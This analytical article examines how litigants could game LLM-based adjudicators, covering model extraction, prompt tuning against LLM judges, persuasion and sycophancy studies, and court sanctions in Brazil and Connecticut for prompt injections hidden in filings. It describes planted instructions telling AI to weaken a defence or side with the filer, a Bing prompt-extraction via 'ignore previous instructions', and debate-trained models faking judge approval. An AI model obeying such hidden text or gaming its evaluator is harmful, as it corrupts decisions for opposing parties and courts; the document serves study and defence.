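On untested drafts, a claim in the bottom row is sixteen times as likely to win as one in the 5% row. After a hundred drafts of each have been tested, the two claims do equally well, so the verdict is little evidence of which was stronger.

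### Private copies of the model

A party without an official simulator can run a public model, which costs little more than a subscription. The operator of the real system can neither count these runs nor limit them. McCormack told The Verge that anyone could already put a dispute into ChatGPT or Claude and get a result, but that the association had built something different. The AI Arbitrator consists of roughly twenty or more agents (AI programs that each handle part of the work), which follow a handbook and draw on past construction cases. A party using a general chatbot lacks the handbook, the cases and the division of labor, so it can imitate the system only loosely. It can imitate a judge who simply pastes the briefs into a public chatbot much more closely.

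Parties can also build a copy from the system's answers. This is easy for a simple predictive tool. Suppose the tool uses d numerical features of a claim and reports a probability of success, p, from the formula

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d.

Each query gives one linear equation in the d + 1 unknown numbers (b and the weights w), so d + 1 well-chosen queries reveal the entire rule, or 21 queries for a tool with 20 features. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used this method, among others, to copy models on commercial prediction services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). An LLM has billions of parameters, so nobody could recover it this way, but a party needs only a copy that behaves similarly on cases like its own. *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Membiela, Haueisen and others, 2025) includes a warning that parties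 may build "shadow" models of the AI Arbitrator to test their arguments, which would favor whoever has the best tools.

### Whether tuning for one model works on another

A private copy is useful only if what works on the copy also works on the real system. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a relevant experiment, in which one LLM answered Swiss law exam questions in free text and another LLM graded the answers. The experiment used two graders, the relatively lenient Qwen3-32B and the stricter DeepSeek-V3.

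The researchers tuned the instructions that told the answering model how to write. In each of six rounds, that model examined answers that had scored lower than its answers under the original instructions, identified the faults and rewrote the instructions to fix them. The researchers kept the best-scoring version. They did this separately for each grader and for four answering models, using 300 practice questions, and then tested the chosen instructions on 2,541 new questions.

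Scores rose in every combination. The table gives the gains in points out of 100, including what happened when instructions tuned for one grader went to the other:

| Answering model | Tuned for strict, graded by strict | Tuned for lenient, graded by strict | Tuned for lenient, graded by lenient | Tuned for strict, graded by lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.40 | 7.17 | 5.45 | 2.31 |
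| Qwen3-32B | 2.79 | 3.50 | 4.20 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.72 | 3.92 | 6.51 | 3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.97 | 12.06 | 6.74 | 5.77 |

For three of the four answering models, practicing on the lenient grader was the best preparation for the strict one. Elganayni and colleagues think this is because the lenient grader's feedback mostly pointed out omissions, which led to flexible, general instructions. The strict grader's feedback led to narrow prohibitions that suited the practice questions, and even to invented legal terms. But there was only one grader of each kind, so some other difference between the two models might explain the pattern. Litigants can still benefit from practicing on a model other than the one that will judge the case, but it is hard to know in advance how much.

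The researchers optimized exam answers rather than briefs. The exams had no opponent or disputed evidence, and a gain of five points would change a win-or-lose verdict only in a close case. However, the researchers needed one set of instructions to work for thousands of questions, while a litigant can tune one brief to one case. The tuning also took a lot of feedback, with each candidate set of instructions scored on 960 answers. That is affordable with a public model but probably not with an official simulator that charges for each run.

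It is also unclear how much of the gain came from gaming. The researchers read the answers to the ten questions with the largest gains, found them longer, more detailed and legally more plausible than the originals, and concluded that the tuning had encouraged better legal reasoning. That is some evidence of improvement, but answers picked for their large gains may not be typical, and no human examiners regraded the full set.

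### Decisions, repeated filings and leaked instructions

Published decisions are free or nearly free, and they show what has won in real cases. Companies already analyze human judges' decisions and sell the results to lawyers. An automated adjudicator's decisions might be more informative, since one system wrote or drafted them all, but arbitral awards are mostly private, and a human arbitrator may have rewritten the reasons. An LLM's stated reasons can also omit what influenced its decision. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which a model's example questions were arranged so that the right answer was always option A. The models of the time then tended to choose A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern, so a party that studied only the stated reasons would have missed it.

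A party with many similar claims can experiment on the real system. An insurer might open half its filings with a timeline and half with a summary of the contract, then compare the results. By standard statistical formulas, the insurer needs about 390 filings of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in its success rate from 50% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a rise to 70%, it needs about 93 of each. Every filing puts real money at stake, and the operator may update the system before the experiment ends. A simulator is far more efficient because the party can run the same claim through it twice, changing only the opening, while a real tribunal will normally decide a claim only once.

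The operator's instructions to the model are harder to obtain, but a single leak can make them available to everyone. In February 2023, a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions by telling it to ignore its previous instructions. An adjudicator's instructions might reveal that it should treat an unsigned change order as unauthorized unless the owner's emails show otherwise. A contractor who learned this would search those emails for evidence of authorization, and could then present a better-supported case. The instructions alone have limited value because they describe what the operator wants, not how the model behaves. But a party that also has access to the same underlying model can run it with those instructions, and this private copy may be nearly as good as an official simulator.

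### Who can afford to learn

Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) is the classic account of why some litigants do better than others under rules that are neutral on their face. Galanter distinguished repeat players, such as insurers and landlords, from "one-shotters", who go to court once or twice in their lives. Repeat players know from experience what works, can spread the cost of expertise over many cases, and can risk losing one case to do better in the rest. These advantages apply almost directly to probing an automated adjudicator. An insurer that spends $50,000 learning what it responds to can use the result in 5,000 claims, at $10 per claim, while an individual claimant would have to recover the whole cost from one.

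Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan showed in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2019) that when one group can change its features more easily than another, the decision-maker's best rule wrongly accepts some members of the first group and wrongly rejects some members of the second.

The document-counting rule from the previous section shows why. A claim is valid if it has at least five genuine documents, and winning is worth 2. Suppose a fake document costs a company 0.5 and an individual 1, so a company can profitably add up to three and an individual only one. If the system demands six documents, it decides individuals' claims correctly but also grants claims by companies with only three or four genuine documents. If it demands eight, it decides companies' claims correctly but refuses valid claims by individuals with five or six genuine documents. If it demands seven, it makes some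 errors of both kinds.

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan proved that subsidizing the individuals can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the system demands six documents, and a free drafting tool then cuts the individuals' cost to 0.5 per fake document. The operator can now demand eight and decide every claim correctly, but no one else gains. An individual with exactly five genuine documents used to win by adding one fake at a cost of 1, and now has to add three at a total cost of 1.5. Companies with valid claims also pay more, and those with invalid claims no longer win.

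In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019), Milli, Miller and colleagues define "social burden" as the average effort or expense deserving people need to get the right decision. They proved that when a decision-maker becomes more accurate by raising the bar against gaming, this burden also rises, and that it can fall hardest on people who were already disadvantaged. An operator that demands more from every filing to prevent gaming may therefore make its system more accurate but harder for honest claimants to use.

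Cheap AI advocates should narrow the gap in basic competence. A subcontractor who could never afford a lawyer can now file a clear, complete claim. She can also test it if the operator offers a free simulator with the same number of runs for everyone. Extra runs also bring diminishing returns to a party with a reasonable case. If each draft has an independent 30% chance of winning, ten drafts will include at least one winner 97% of the time, so an insurer that tests a thousand drafts can add at most three percentage points.

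The gap is likely to widen for weak cases. If each draft has a 1% chance of winning, ten drafts give about a 10% chance and a thousand make a win almost certain, so large probing budgets help most the parties who ought to lose. The insurer can also check its private copy of the system against thousands of its own past results, which a one-shotter cannot get from any chatbot. Equal access to good drafting therefore does not give both sides an equal ability to probe the system.

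## Winning by argument and framing

A party that knows how an automated adjudicator decides can use that knowledge openly, by making better arguments or wording the same argument to suit the model, in a filing that its opponent can read and answer. Judges are supposed to be open to some of this influence. They must hear both sides before deciding, and a hearing would be pointless if nothing the parties said could change the result. But the merits would hardly matter if the better advocate always won.

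In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how LLMs handle this tension. Persuadability is how far a judge's decision depends on who argues each side, with the merits held fixed. Suttle and Lillis don't claim there is a correct amount of it. A judge with none would be ignoring the parties' arguments, and one with the maximum would be deciding only by which advocate was better.

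### Measuring persuadability

For the experiment, Suttle and Lillis chose 15 appeals that had divided the judges who heard them, because argument could reasonably matter in such cases. Five came from the US federal courts of appeals, five from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and five from the Irish Supreme Court. Four LLMs (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) acted as advocates, instructed to be honest and make the strongest case they could for one side. Working from a summary of each case, they wrote 1,200 arguments in total, each up to 300 words long.

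In each trial, a judge model read the facts, the legal issue and one argument for each side, written by two different advocates, and then named the winner. Suttle and Lillis ran about 24,000 trials with 20 judge configurations, some of which were the same model with more or less reasoning. Sides were assigned at random, so an advocate that won much more than half its trials must have done so because of its arguments.

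For any two advocates, a judge's pairwise persuadability is

|m₁ − m₂| ÷ 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of trials each advocate won against the other and n is the number of trials between them. If GPT-5.1 beats GPT-4o in 80 trials out of 100, the score is 60 ÷ 200 = 0.3. The lowest possible score is 0, when the two win equally often, and the highest is 0.5, when one always wins. At 0.3, a party's average chance of winning is 80% if it has the stronger advocate and its opponent has the weaker one, and 20% if they swap.

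Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. In the widest mismatch, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. These figures are slightly too high because the formula counts every departure from an even split, including those due to chance. With about 100 trials per pair, even if the judge decided by coin toss, one advocate would appear to win about 54% of the time. But all 20 configurations showed a statistically significant effect.

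The table groups the judges by size and by whether their developers have released the weights. A court can run a model on its own computers if the weights are released. The last column comes from a separate test, described below.

| Judge models | Stronger advocate's win rate in the widest mismatch | Decisions changed by a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|
| Large, closed (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1) | 66–79% | 7–19% |
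| Large, open (DeepSeek 3.1, Qwen3-32B) | 75–91% | 74–93% |
| Small, closed (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano) | 63–85% | 29–82% |
| Small, open (Mistral Small, Magistral Small, Qwen3-8B) | 68–78% | 72–86% |

The large open models were the easiest to persuade, which is a drawback for courts that want to keep case files on their own machines. More reasoning tended to make the large closed models slightly harder to persuade, but it often made the others easier to persuade.

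In *Judge Dread?*, an article for Irish solicitors, Suttle (2026) worries that a highly persuadable system would favor whoever can afford the best advocate, human or AI. The experiment shows that advocacy can change an LLM's decisions, but it had no human baseline, so it doesn't show that LLMs are more persuadable than human judges. Judges also respond to the quality of lawyers, and Suttle points out that comparing how persuadable the two are would require experimenting on judges.

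### Why a low score can be misleading

A judge model might get a low persuadability score because it assesses the case independently and doesn't change its assessment, or because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. In the second case, neither advocate would win much more often than the other.

To separate these explanations, Suttle and Lillis first had each model decide the cases without any arguments, then gave it a single argument, written by GPT-5.1, for the side it had rejected. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average persuadability of all the judges in the main experiment, yet it changed its decision 82% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had replaced Gemini 3 Pro by then, did so only 7–11% of the time. An operator who chose the model with the lowest persuadability score would therefore have picked one that usually reversed its decision after reading one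 opposing argument.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar weakness in GPT-4o, which judged claims about Covid and climate change. Its accuracy fell sharply when a single adviser was confidently wrong, but was steadier when two advisers argued opposite sides. An LLM judge is therefore most vulnerable to a confident but wrong argument when the other party doesn't answer it, or answers it badly.

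Suttle and Lillis also reran the trials between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. This changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. Some of these changes are ordinary inconsistency. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer in 11% of trials, but even without arguments it gave its usual answer only about 90% of the time, so two identical runs might have differed about as often. The effect of order is clearer for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave its usual answer at least 95% of the time without arguments but changed 16–18% of its decisions when the order was reversed.

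Parties can choose the order of their own evidence, though they usually can't choose who goes first. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated Chinese civil trials with LLMs as judge, plaintiff and defendant. Another LLM call scored each simulated judgment against the real one. In a set of 30 cases, changing the order of the evidence lowered the average score from 5.47 to 5.09, about the same drop as when the judge could no longer look up statutes.

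### Legal content and style

Persuadability would be much less worrying if the stronger advocates won because they found better legal points. In one of two tests of this, Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments that the real lawyers had made. In all eight pairings, the advocate with the summary won more often than its opponent, which was the same model without the summary. Its win rate ranged from 51% to 68%, though only one of the eight results was statistically significant by itself.

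Second, they compared countries. LLMs can probably draw on more American law than Irish law, so if legal content matters, the choice of advocate should make more difference in the American cases. It did in 34 of 40 comparisons, but the variation between countries was significant in only 13. Legal content therefore seems to matter, but the experiment can't show how much.

Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments and chose the one in each pair more likely to persuade a judge. Both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate overall, as the LLM judges did. Neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the LLM judges consistently found it the least persuasive. This might mean that the LLM judges respond to something lawyers don't value. But the two graduates agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs, so their choices are an unreliable benchmark.

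The number of arguments also mattered, but its effect depended on the model. When one side made more arguments than the other, Gemini 3 Pro favored the side with fewer about 56% of the time, while the Qwen models favored the side with more 55–59% of the time. A party that knew which model would decide its case could add or remove arguments accordingly. The effect is small, however, and it is hard to say what counts as one argument. Two human annotators agreed on the number in only one of 50 sample texts, and an LLM then did the counting for the full experiment.

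### Persuasive wording

A legal argument can be persuasive because it is right. To exclude that explanation, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion on wrong answers to mathematics problems in *Can You Trick the Grader?* They took up to 100 questions from each of six collections, had GPT-4o write solutions containing deliberate errors, and asked 14 LLMs to grade them from 0 to 5. They then added a sentence or so of persuasion to the solutions without changing the mathematics.

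The seven techniques tested included flattery, pity, a claim that most people agreed with the solution, and a claim that an expert had checked it. The most effective overall was an appeal to consistency, a claim that the grader had approved similar reasoning before. In the detailed results for four graders, the average score rose with this technique in 22 of 24 combinations of grader and question set, by an average of 3.55% where it rose. With pity, it rose in only seven. The largest increase was 8%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo's average on one set rose from 3.88 to 4.19. GPT-4o was the most resistant grader, but its scores still rose by up to 4.2%.

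These are small changes on a five-point scale, and most would not turn a losing claim into a winning one. But combining techniques increased the effect, and instructions to resist persuasion only partly removed it. Larger models weren't much more resistant. Every solution was wrong, so none of the gain can have come from showing a solution's merits more clearly.

Newer models are barely swayed by some of these cues. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, had LLMs choose the better of two answers, then changed something that shouldn't matter and asked again. They compared GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o with five models from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 of every 100 verdicts by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 of every 100 by GPT-4o, after subtracting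 the changes that occurred when the same prompt was repeated. For the newer models, the figure was at most 6. Telling the newer models that most people preferred the worse answer also had little effect.

The newer models reacted no less strongly than older ones to emotional tone and citations. On mathematics and science questions, they chose the better answer 94–98% of the time with the original wording and 77–84% of the time across the tests that added padding or emotion. Some of these changes may have been justified. Both answers to each question were correct and the better one was only clearer, so an angry or tearful rewrite may have removed that clarity.

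The same study tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. They cost about one thirty-seventh as much as the newer LLMs, which might appeal to an operator with many small claims, but they were easier to sway. Qwen3.8-27B changed 6% of its verdicts when told that a majority preferred the worse answer, while two decision models built on it changed 26% and 27%. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%.

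In many of these tests, the cue counted against the answer that contained it. All five newer LLMs penalized padding, for example, and the decision models tended to reject answers with invented citations. These penalties are hard to exploit because a litigant can't add padding or anger to an opponent's filing. They could still produce wrong decisions, because someone without a lawyer may write an angry, repetitive account of a good claim. If a chatbot removed the anger, that adaptation would make the decision more accurate.

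### Deference to legal authority

Judges are supposed to defer to statutes and binding precedents, so a party has good reason to present its argument as settled law. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs defer too readily. They wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of European Union law affects another, such as whether a later act repeals an earlier one. Seven models answered them with no documents, with the genuine legal texts, and with altered texts. In the altered texts, changes to dates, exceptions or the relationship between laws suggested a wrong answer without stating it. The instructions allowed the models to disregard a text that seemed misleading.

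The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models:

| Model | No texts | Genuine texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 |

Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the larger models were clearly following the altered texts, often on questions they could answer correctly from memory. Llama 3.1 was less affected, but it also gained least from the genuine texts, so it may simply have made less use of any text it was given. Altering only a fifth of the material still cut GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy from 88.4% with genuine texts to 35.7%.

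The experiment shows that a model's own knowledge of the law offers little protection when a party misstates the law in an official-looking form and nobody objects. It would be harsh to call all of this gullibility, since a human judge who had only the altered statute would probably reach the same wrong answer. In a real case, an opponent could also produce the genuine text.

### Pressure after a decision

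Parties may also be able to argue with a decision after the system makes it. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini choose between two chatbot answers to each of 100 prompts, then challenged their choices. Some challenges only expressed doubt, some said that experts disagreed, and some gave reasons for preferring the other answer.

When Dutta and Moharir neutrally asked the models to reconsider, none of the 200 decisions changed. When they argued for the answer the model had rejected, 49% changed, and when they claimed that experts disagreed, 74% did. Human preferences were available for most of the answer pairs, and in 64% of the reversals on those pairs, the model switched away from the answer people preferred.

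In a second test, the challenge favored an answer chosen without regard to the model's first decision. Only 19.4% of decisions changed, or 31.7% when the challenge cited experts. Part of this drop occurred because many challenges now supported the answer the model had already chosen. But the models also moved toward the favored answer no more than they did under neutral reconsideration, so the pressure seems to have unsettled their decisions without steering them. In a two-party case, this would still help the party that lost, because any reversal is in its favor.

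Suttle and Lillis ran a similar test on their legal cases and found large differences between newer models. They showed each model its own earlier decision, followed by an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 55–66% of trials, compared with 11–18% when it saw the argument without its earlier decision. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed theirs in 6–11%. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's reversals to sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with the user.

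How much this matters depends on the procedure. Parties using the AI Arbitrator see only the final award, so they can't argue for changes to a draft. If a system invited objections to its draft decisions, the losing side could do so, but the system could also correct real mistakes.

### When framing counts as gaming

A litigant games an adjudicator by adding flattery to a wrong answer, but not by finding a relevant precedent that the other side missed, even if the precedent wins a case that seemed lost. Most advocacy falls between these two. Changing only the style of an argument isn't necessarily gaming, because a clearer style can help a judge see what the argument already contained.

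Techniques are better judged by whether they help valid or invalid claims more. Suppose, using invented figures, that putting a timeline first raises the success rate of valid claims from 80% to 90% and that of invalid claims from 20% to 22%. The timeline mostly helps the adjudicator recognize merit. If a confident tone raises the two rates from 80% to 85% and from 20% to 40%, it mostly hides the lack of merit. This test requires cases with known answers, so it can't be applied to the split appeals that Suttle and Lillis used, where competent judges disagreed about who should win.

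The same words can also be a trick in one setting and a proper argument in another. A grader's past approval of similar reasoning has no bearing on whether a sum is correct, but in court, the claim that a tribunal has decided similar cases the same way is an ordinary appeal to precedent if it is true.

Gaming, as defined here, depends on the effect on decisions rather than on misconduct, so it can include the rhetoric that lawyers have always used and nobody calls cheating. A lawyer who cuts a brief from five points to three because Gemini seems to prefer short lists has broken no rule. But if the cut wins a case that should have lost, the system is less accurate than its score on past cases suggested. The opponent can read the filing and copy the technique, which may cancel the advantage. To do so, the opponent must first notice the technique, and flattery is easier to notice than a choice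 of three points over five.

Better advocacy can also improve decisions. In simulated trials by Chen and colleagues, strengthening the plaintiff's side raised the average score from 5.47 to 5.82, while strengthening the defendant's side lowered it to 4.91. They suggest that a clear plaintiff helps the judge identify the claim and who might be liable. Alternatively, plaintiffs may have won most of the real cases, so anything that helped them would bring the simulated judgments closer to the real ones.

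### Advocates that practice against a judge

None of the experiments on legal persuasion described above trained an advocate over time against one fixed judge, as a repeat player with a private copy of the system could. Suttle and Lillis did not tell their advocates which model would judge them. Their results therefore measure the effect of general skill, and an advocate that had practiced against a particular judge might do better.

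Several legal simulations train their lawyer agents. In *AgentCourt* (2024), the agents learned from 1,000 simulated civil cases and then scored 12.1% better on a legal benchmark. In *ASP2LJ* (2025), they improved through feedback on their use of law, their logic and the depth of their analysis. Both papers measure legal skill rather than success in winning cases that should be lost. *LegalSim* (2025) comes closer to measuring that success. It trained a litigant program over 300 simulated disputes, but the program learned procedural tactics rather than arguments, and the judge alternated between disputes.

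In the closest experiment, which is outside law, a model called Alice trained against an AI judge (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). Without an opponent, Alice learned tricks such as impersonation and announcing that "the judge is convinced", and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge's performance held up better when an opponent, Bob, could reply. With a weaker judge, performance held up better still when Alice could then answer Bob.

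Practice at persuading a judge doesn't always make the judge less accurate. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), debating strategies evolved through tournaments that rewarded only persuading an LLM judge, and the judge's accuracy rose as the debaters became more persuasive. But deceptive strategies overtook the early leaders in the last two generations, so running the tournaments for more generations might have changed the result.

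## Hidden instructions and false material in filings

A party can put text in a filing that only a machine will process, unlike an argument tuned to suit a model, which an opponent can read and answer. Prompt injection means placing text in a document so that an AI system reads it as an instruction. In 2026, courts in Brazil and the United States sanctioned people who had tried it.

This kind of gaming has no close equivalent with human judges, who would recognize an instruction in a party's brief as part of the brief. Old case files therefore probably contain few examples of it, if any.

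### Why a model can mistake a document for an instruction

*AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) explains that an LLM receives its operator's instructions and the parties' documents as one stream of text, with no reliable technical barrier marking the documents as data rather than instructions. If an operator writes "Decide whether the contractor deserves payment" and the software adds the claim, the reply and the exhibits, the model bases its answer on all of this text together. Its developers trained it to follow instructions, so it has to infer from wording and position which sentences come from the operator and which from a party. A prompt injection succeeds when the model mistakes a party's text for the operator's instructions.

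A Stanford student got Bing's chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions by typing a command directly into the chat. In litigation, prompt injection is usually indirect, because a party puts the command in a document that someone else later gives to an AI system.

Legal documents make the model's task harder because they are full of legitimate instructions. A claim asks the tribunal to order a payment, and a contract lists what each party must do. An automated adjudicator can't ignore all such language, because it has to decide which requests and duties to enforce.

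A party can easily put hidden instructions in a filing because the party writes it and the system has to process it. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), by Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, describes a similar problem in police work, where investigators use LLMs to search seized devices whose contents the suspect largely controlled. The paper describes a "perception gap" in which people, ordinary software and LLMs can get different content from the same file. A PDF, for example, stores its text separately from the appearance of the page. Most AI systems work from the stored text, so they may process words that a person looking at the page would not see.

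Breitinger and his co-authors showed that text planted on a device could change an LLM's reported conclusion. If the system had the necessary permissions, the text could also make it write files to the investigator's computer and open network connections. These were demonstrations under particular conditions, so they don't show how often such attacks would work.

### The Brazilian labor case

On May 12, 2026, a labor court in Parauapebas, Pará, Brazil, fined two lawyers for hiding an instruction in a petition they filed for a worker claiming R$842,500 in severance, overtime, hazard pay and other items. *Quando a petição vira armadilha* quotes the ruling at length. Its author, Sagin, who chairs the AI commission of the bar in the Brazilian state of Mato Grosso, calls it the country's first public precedent for punishing lawyers over prompt injection.

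The hidden text told any AI system to contest the petition only superficially and leave its documents unchallenged. Because contesting a petition is the defendant's job, the instruction would have been most useful if the defendant's lawyer had asked a chatbot to draft the reply. Press reports instead described the text as an attack on Galileu, a generative system mentioned in the ruling that helps labor judges and their staff draft decisions. Sagin points out that the text could also have affected an AI tool used by the defendant or the court. The defendant never responded to the claim, so no AI wrote a defense, and the worker won part of what he asked for.

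Accounts differ on who found the text. Sagin writes that the court noticed formal anomalies in the document while analyzing it. Marques, in *Prompt injection*, credits Galileu, as does the Tom's Hardware headline, *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*. The case is some evidence that a court's own system can resist a crude attempt, but only if Galileu flagged the text.

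The court relied on provisions of Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure that require good faith and allow fines of up to 20% of the amount claimed for acts against the dignity of justice. It set the fine at 10%, about R$84,250 (roughly $16,000), which the two lawyers owe jointly to the federal government. The conduct was serious and the court wanted to deter others, but the text had caused no actual harm. The court also notified the state bar and the regional labor court's oversight office. These accounts mention no appeal.

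The Code normally leaves it to the bar to discipline lawyers. The court held that this protection exists to keep lawyers independent when they represent clients and does not cover sabotage. It did not fine the worker, who had neither the technical knowledge nor the access to write the petition.

The court also held that the offense was complete once the lawyers filed the document, whether or not anyone used AI to process it. A rule requiring proof of influence would be very hard to enforce, because an LLM's stated reasons can omit what influenced its decision.

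### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

The first known American sanction came three months later, in a Connecticut court that did not use AI to review filings. Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, was suing the New York Bariatric Group over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. The court's chief clerk had refused Elliott's request for a default, a ruling against a party that fails to respond as required. On July 24, 2026, Elliott filed a new motion for default with hidden instructions for any AI model to agree with the filing and work toward reversing the clerk's refusal.

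The court noticed unusual white space in two of Elliott's filings. Bush and Gray write that Judge Walter Spader Jr. was reviewing the docket on paper at the time, while 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* credits someone working for the court with the discovery. On July 31, Spader ordered Elliott to appear and explain, and warned against hiding text. Elliott then hid more text, including jokes and a link to a video, some of it on the morning of the August 4 hearing.

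Elliott described the original instructions as an audit to find out whether the court used AI. Spader did not believe this. An audit also does not explain why Elliott told the AI to take his side, since he could have tested for AI without doing so.

In his decision of August 6, Spader compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, in which one side contacts the decision-maker without the other side's knowledge. Such contact is improper because the other side can't respond to it. Spader also imagined a party arranging for an automated agent to communicate secretly with a juror during a trial. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the decision at length.

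Elliott's message reached no one, because there was no AI to receive it. Spader argued that it was still improper, just as a concealed falsehood is improper even if the person it was meant to deceive never reads it. On this reasoning, the message was improper because it was concealed. Spader wrote that Elliott could have addressed the court's or the opponent's AI in visible text. His comparison therefore gives courts no reason to punish a visible appeal to an AI, or a brief whose wording a party has tuned on a private copy of the model.

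Connecticut's rules on AI, adopted earlier in 2026, cover unreliable output, such as invented citations, but not manipulated input. Spader relied instead on the court's inherent authority and the general duties of good faith and candor. He took away Elliott's right to file electronically, so future filings must be on paper, which removes any text that exists only in the electronic file. He called this the narrowest measure that would reliably address the conduct, and he let the lawsuit continue.

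Spader welcomed honest uses of AI, especially by people who can't afford a lawyer. He had used Google's Gemini to translate the Brazilian ruling he cited, and Westlaw's AI features to check his authorities. So a court that doesn't use AI to review filings may still give outside documents to an AI system for other purposes.

404 Media uploaded Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, and ChatGPT ruled against the motion. Asked whether the document contained a prompt injection, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it. This is mildly reassuring, but it was an informal test of one chatbot, and 404 Media did not report testing the same motion without the hidden text. A human had already refused a similar request, so the motion may have been easy to reject. ChatGPT's statement that it ignored the text is weak evidence, since LLMs often explain their own decisions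 inaccurately.

Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) mentions earlier informal tests by lawyers in which some models pointed out the hidden text and others did not. It also mentions that Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel had warned a year before that invisible instructions could bias an AI summary of a brief.

### Later cases and court rules

More Brazilian cases followed within weeks of the Parauapebas ruling. In June 2026, a judge in the state of Paraíba fined a lawyer R$32,800 for hidden commands in a petition, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026). An appeal judge refused to suspend the penalties while the lawyer challenged them, the same outlet reported in *Caso inédito* (2026). In Rondônia, the bar provisionally suspended a lawyer under investigation for the same technique. The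 bar acted before formally receiving the court's report, according to Rondônia Dinâmica (2026).

By September, the problem had reached Brazil's Supreme Court. Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*, reports that two justices voted to fine a lawyer who had admitted the tactic and blamed it on "anguish". One of them, Cristiano Zanin, denied using AI to write votes. On October 1, Pontes (2026), in *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*, reported that Justice Alexandre de Moraes had fined a lawyer R$5,000 for hidden commands in a petition. That lawyer was defending a man accused over the January 8, 2023, attacks on Brazil's government buildings. It is unclear whether the two reports concern the same case.

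Brazilian courts have also issued guidance. Rondônia's state court did so in 2025, before any of these fines, and its recommendations, as listed by Sagin, include keeping logs, converting documents to plain text, testing systems for weaknesses before approving them, and requiring human review. A technical note from the Minas Gerais state courts (CIJMG, 2026) classes hidden prompts as procedural fraud and describes the judge's own conduct when using AI as the most effective barrier. In July 2026, Acre's state court adopted that note and a federal court's security protocol (Tribunal de Justiça do Acre, *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026*, 2026).

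The judge's care is an unreliable safeguard because one of the main reasons to use AI summaries is to save the time of reading the whole file. A judge who uses a summary that way probably won't notice if it omits half the defense, though one who reads the whole file and uses AI only as a check probably will.

### How often hidden commands succeed

No court appears to have published a success rate for hidden commands against its own system, and the research offers little that applies directly to courts. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 works on LLMs that evaluate text, selected from 863. It reports significant vulnerabilities and covers an attack that makes an LLM judge pick the answer the attacker prefers. But these judges mostly score the output of other AI systems, and they don't weigh evidence from two opposing parties.

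Spotlighting is a defense that marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the developer's instructions. In a 2024 study cited by Breitinger and colleagues, it reduced the success rate of attacks from over 50% to below 2%. Its developers warned that an attacker who knew a fixed marking scheme could imitate it. The rate below 2% therefore applies to attackers who have not adapted to the defense, and the historical comparison has the same weakness.

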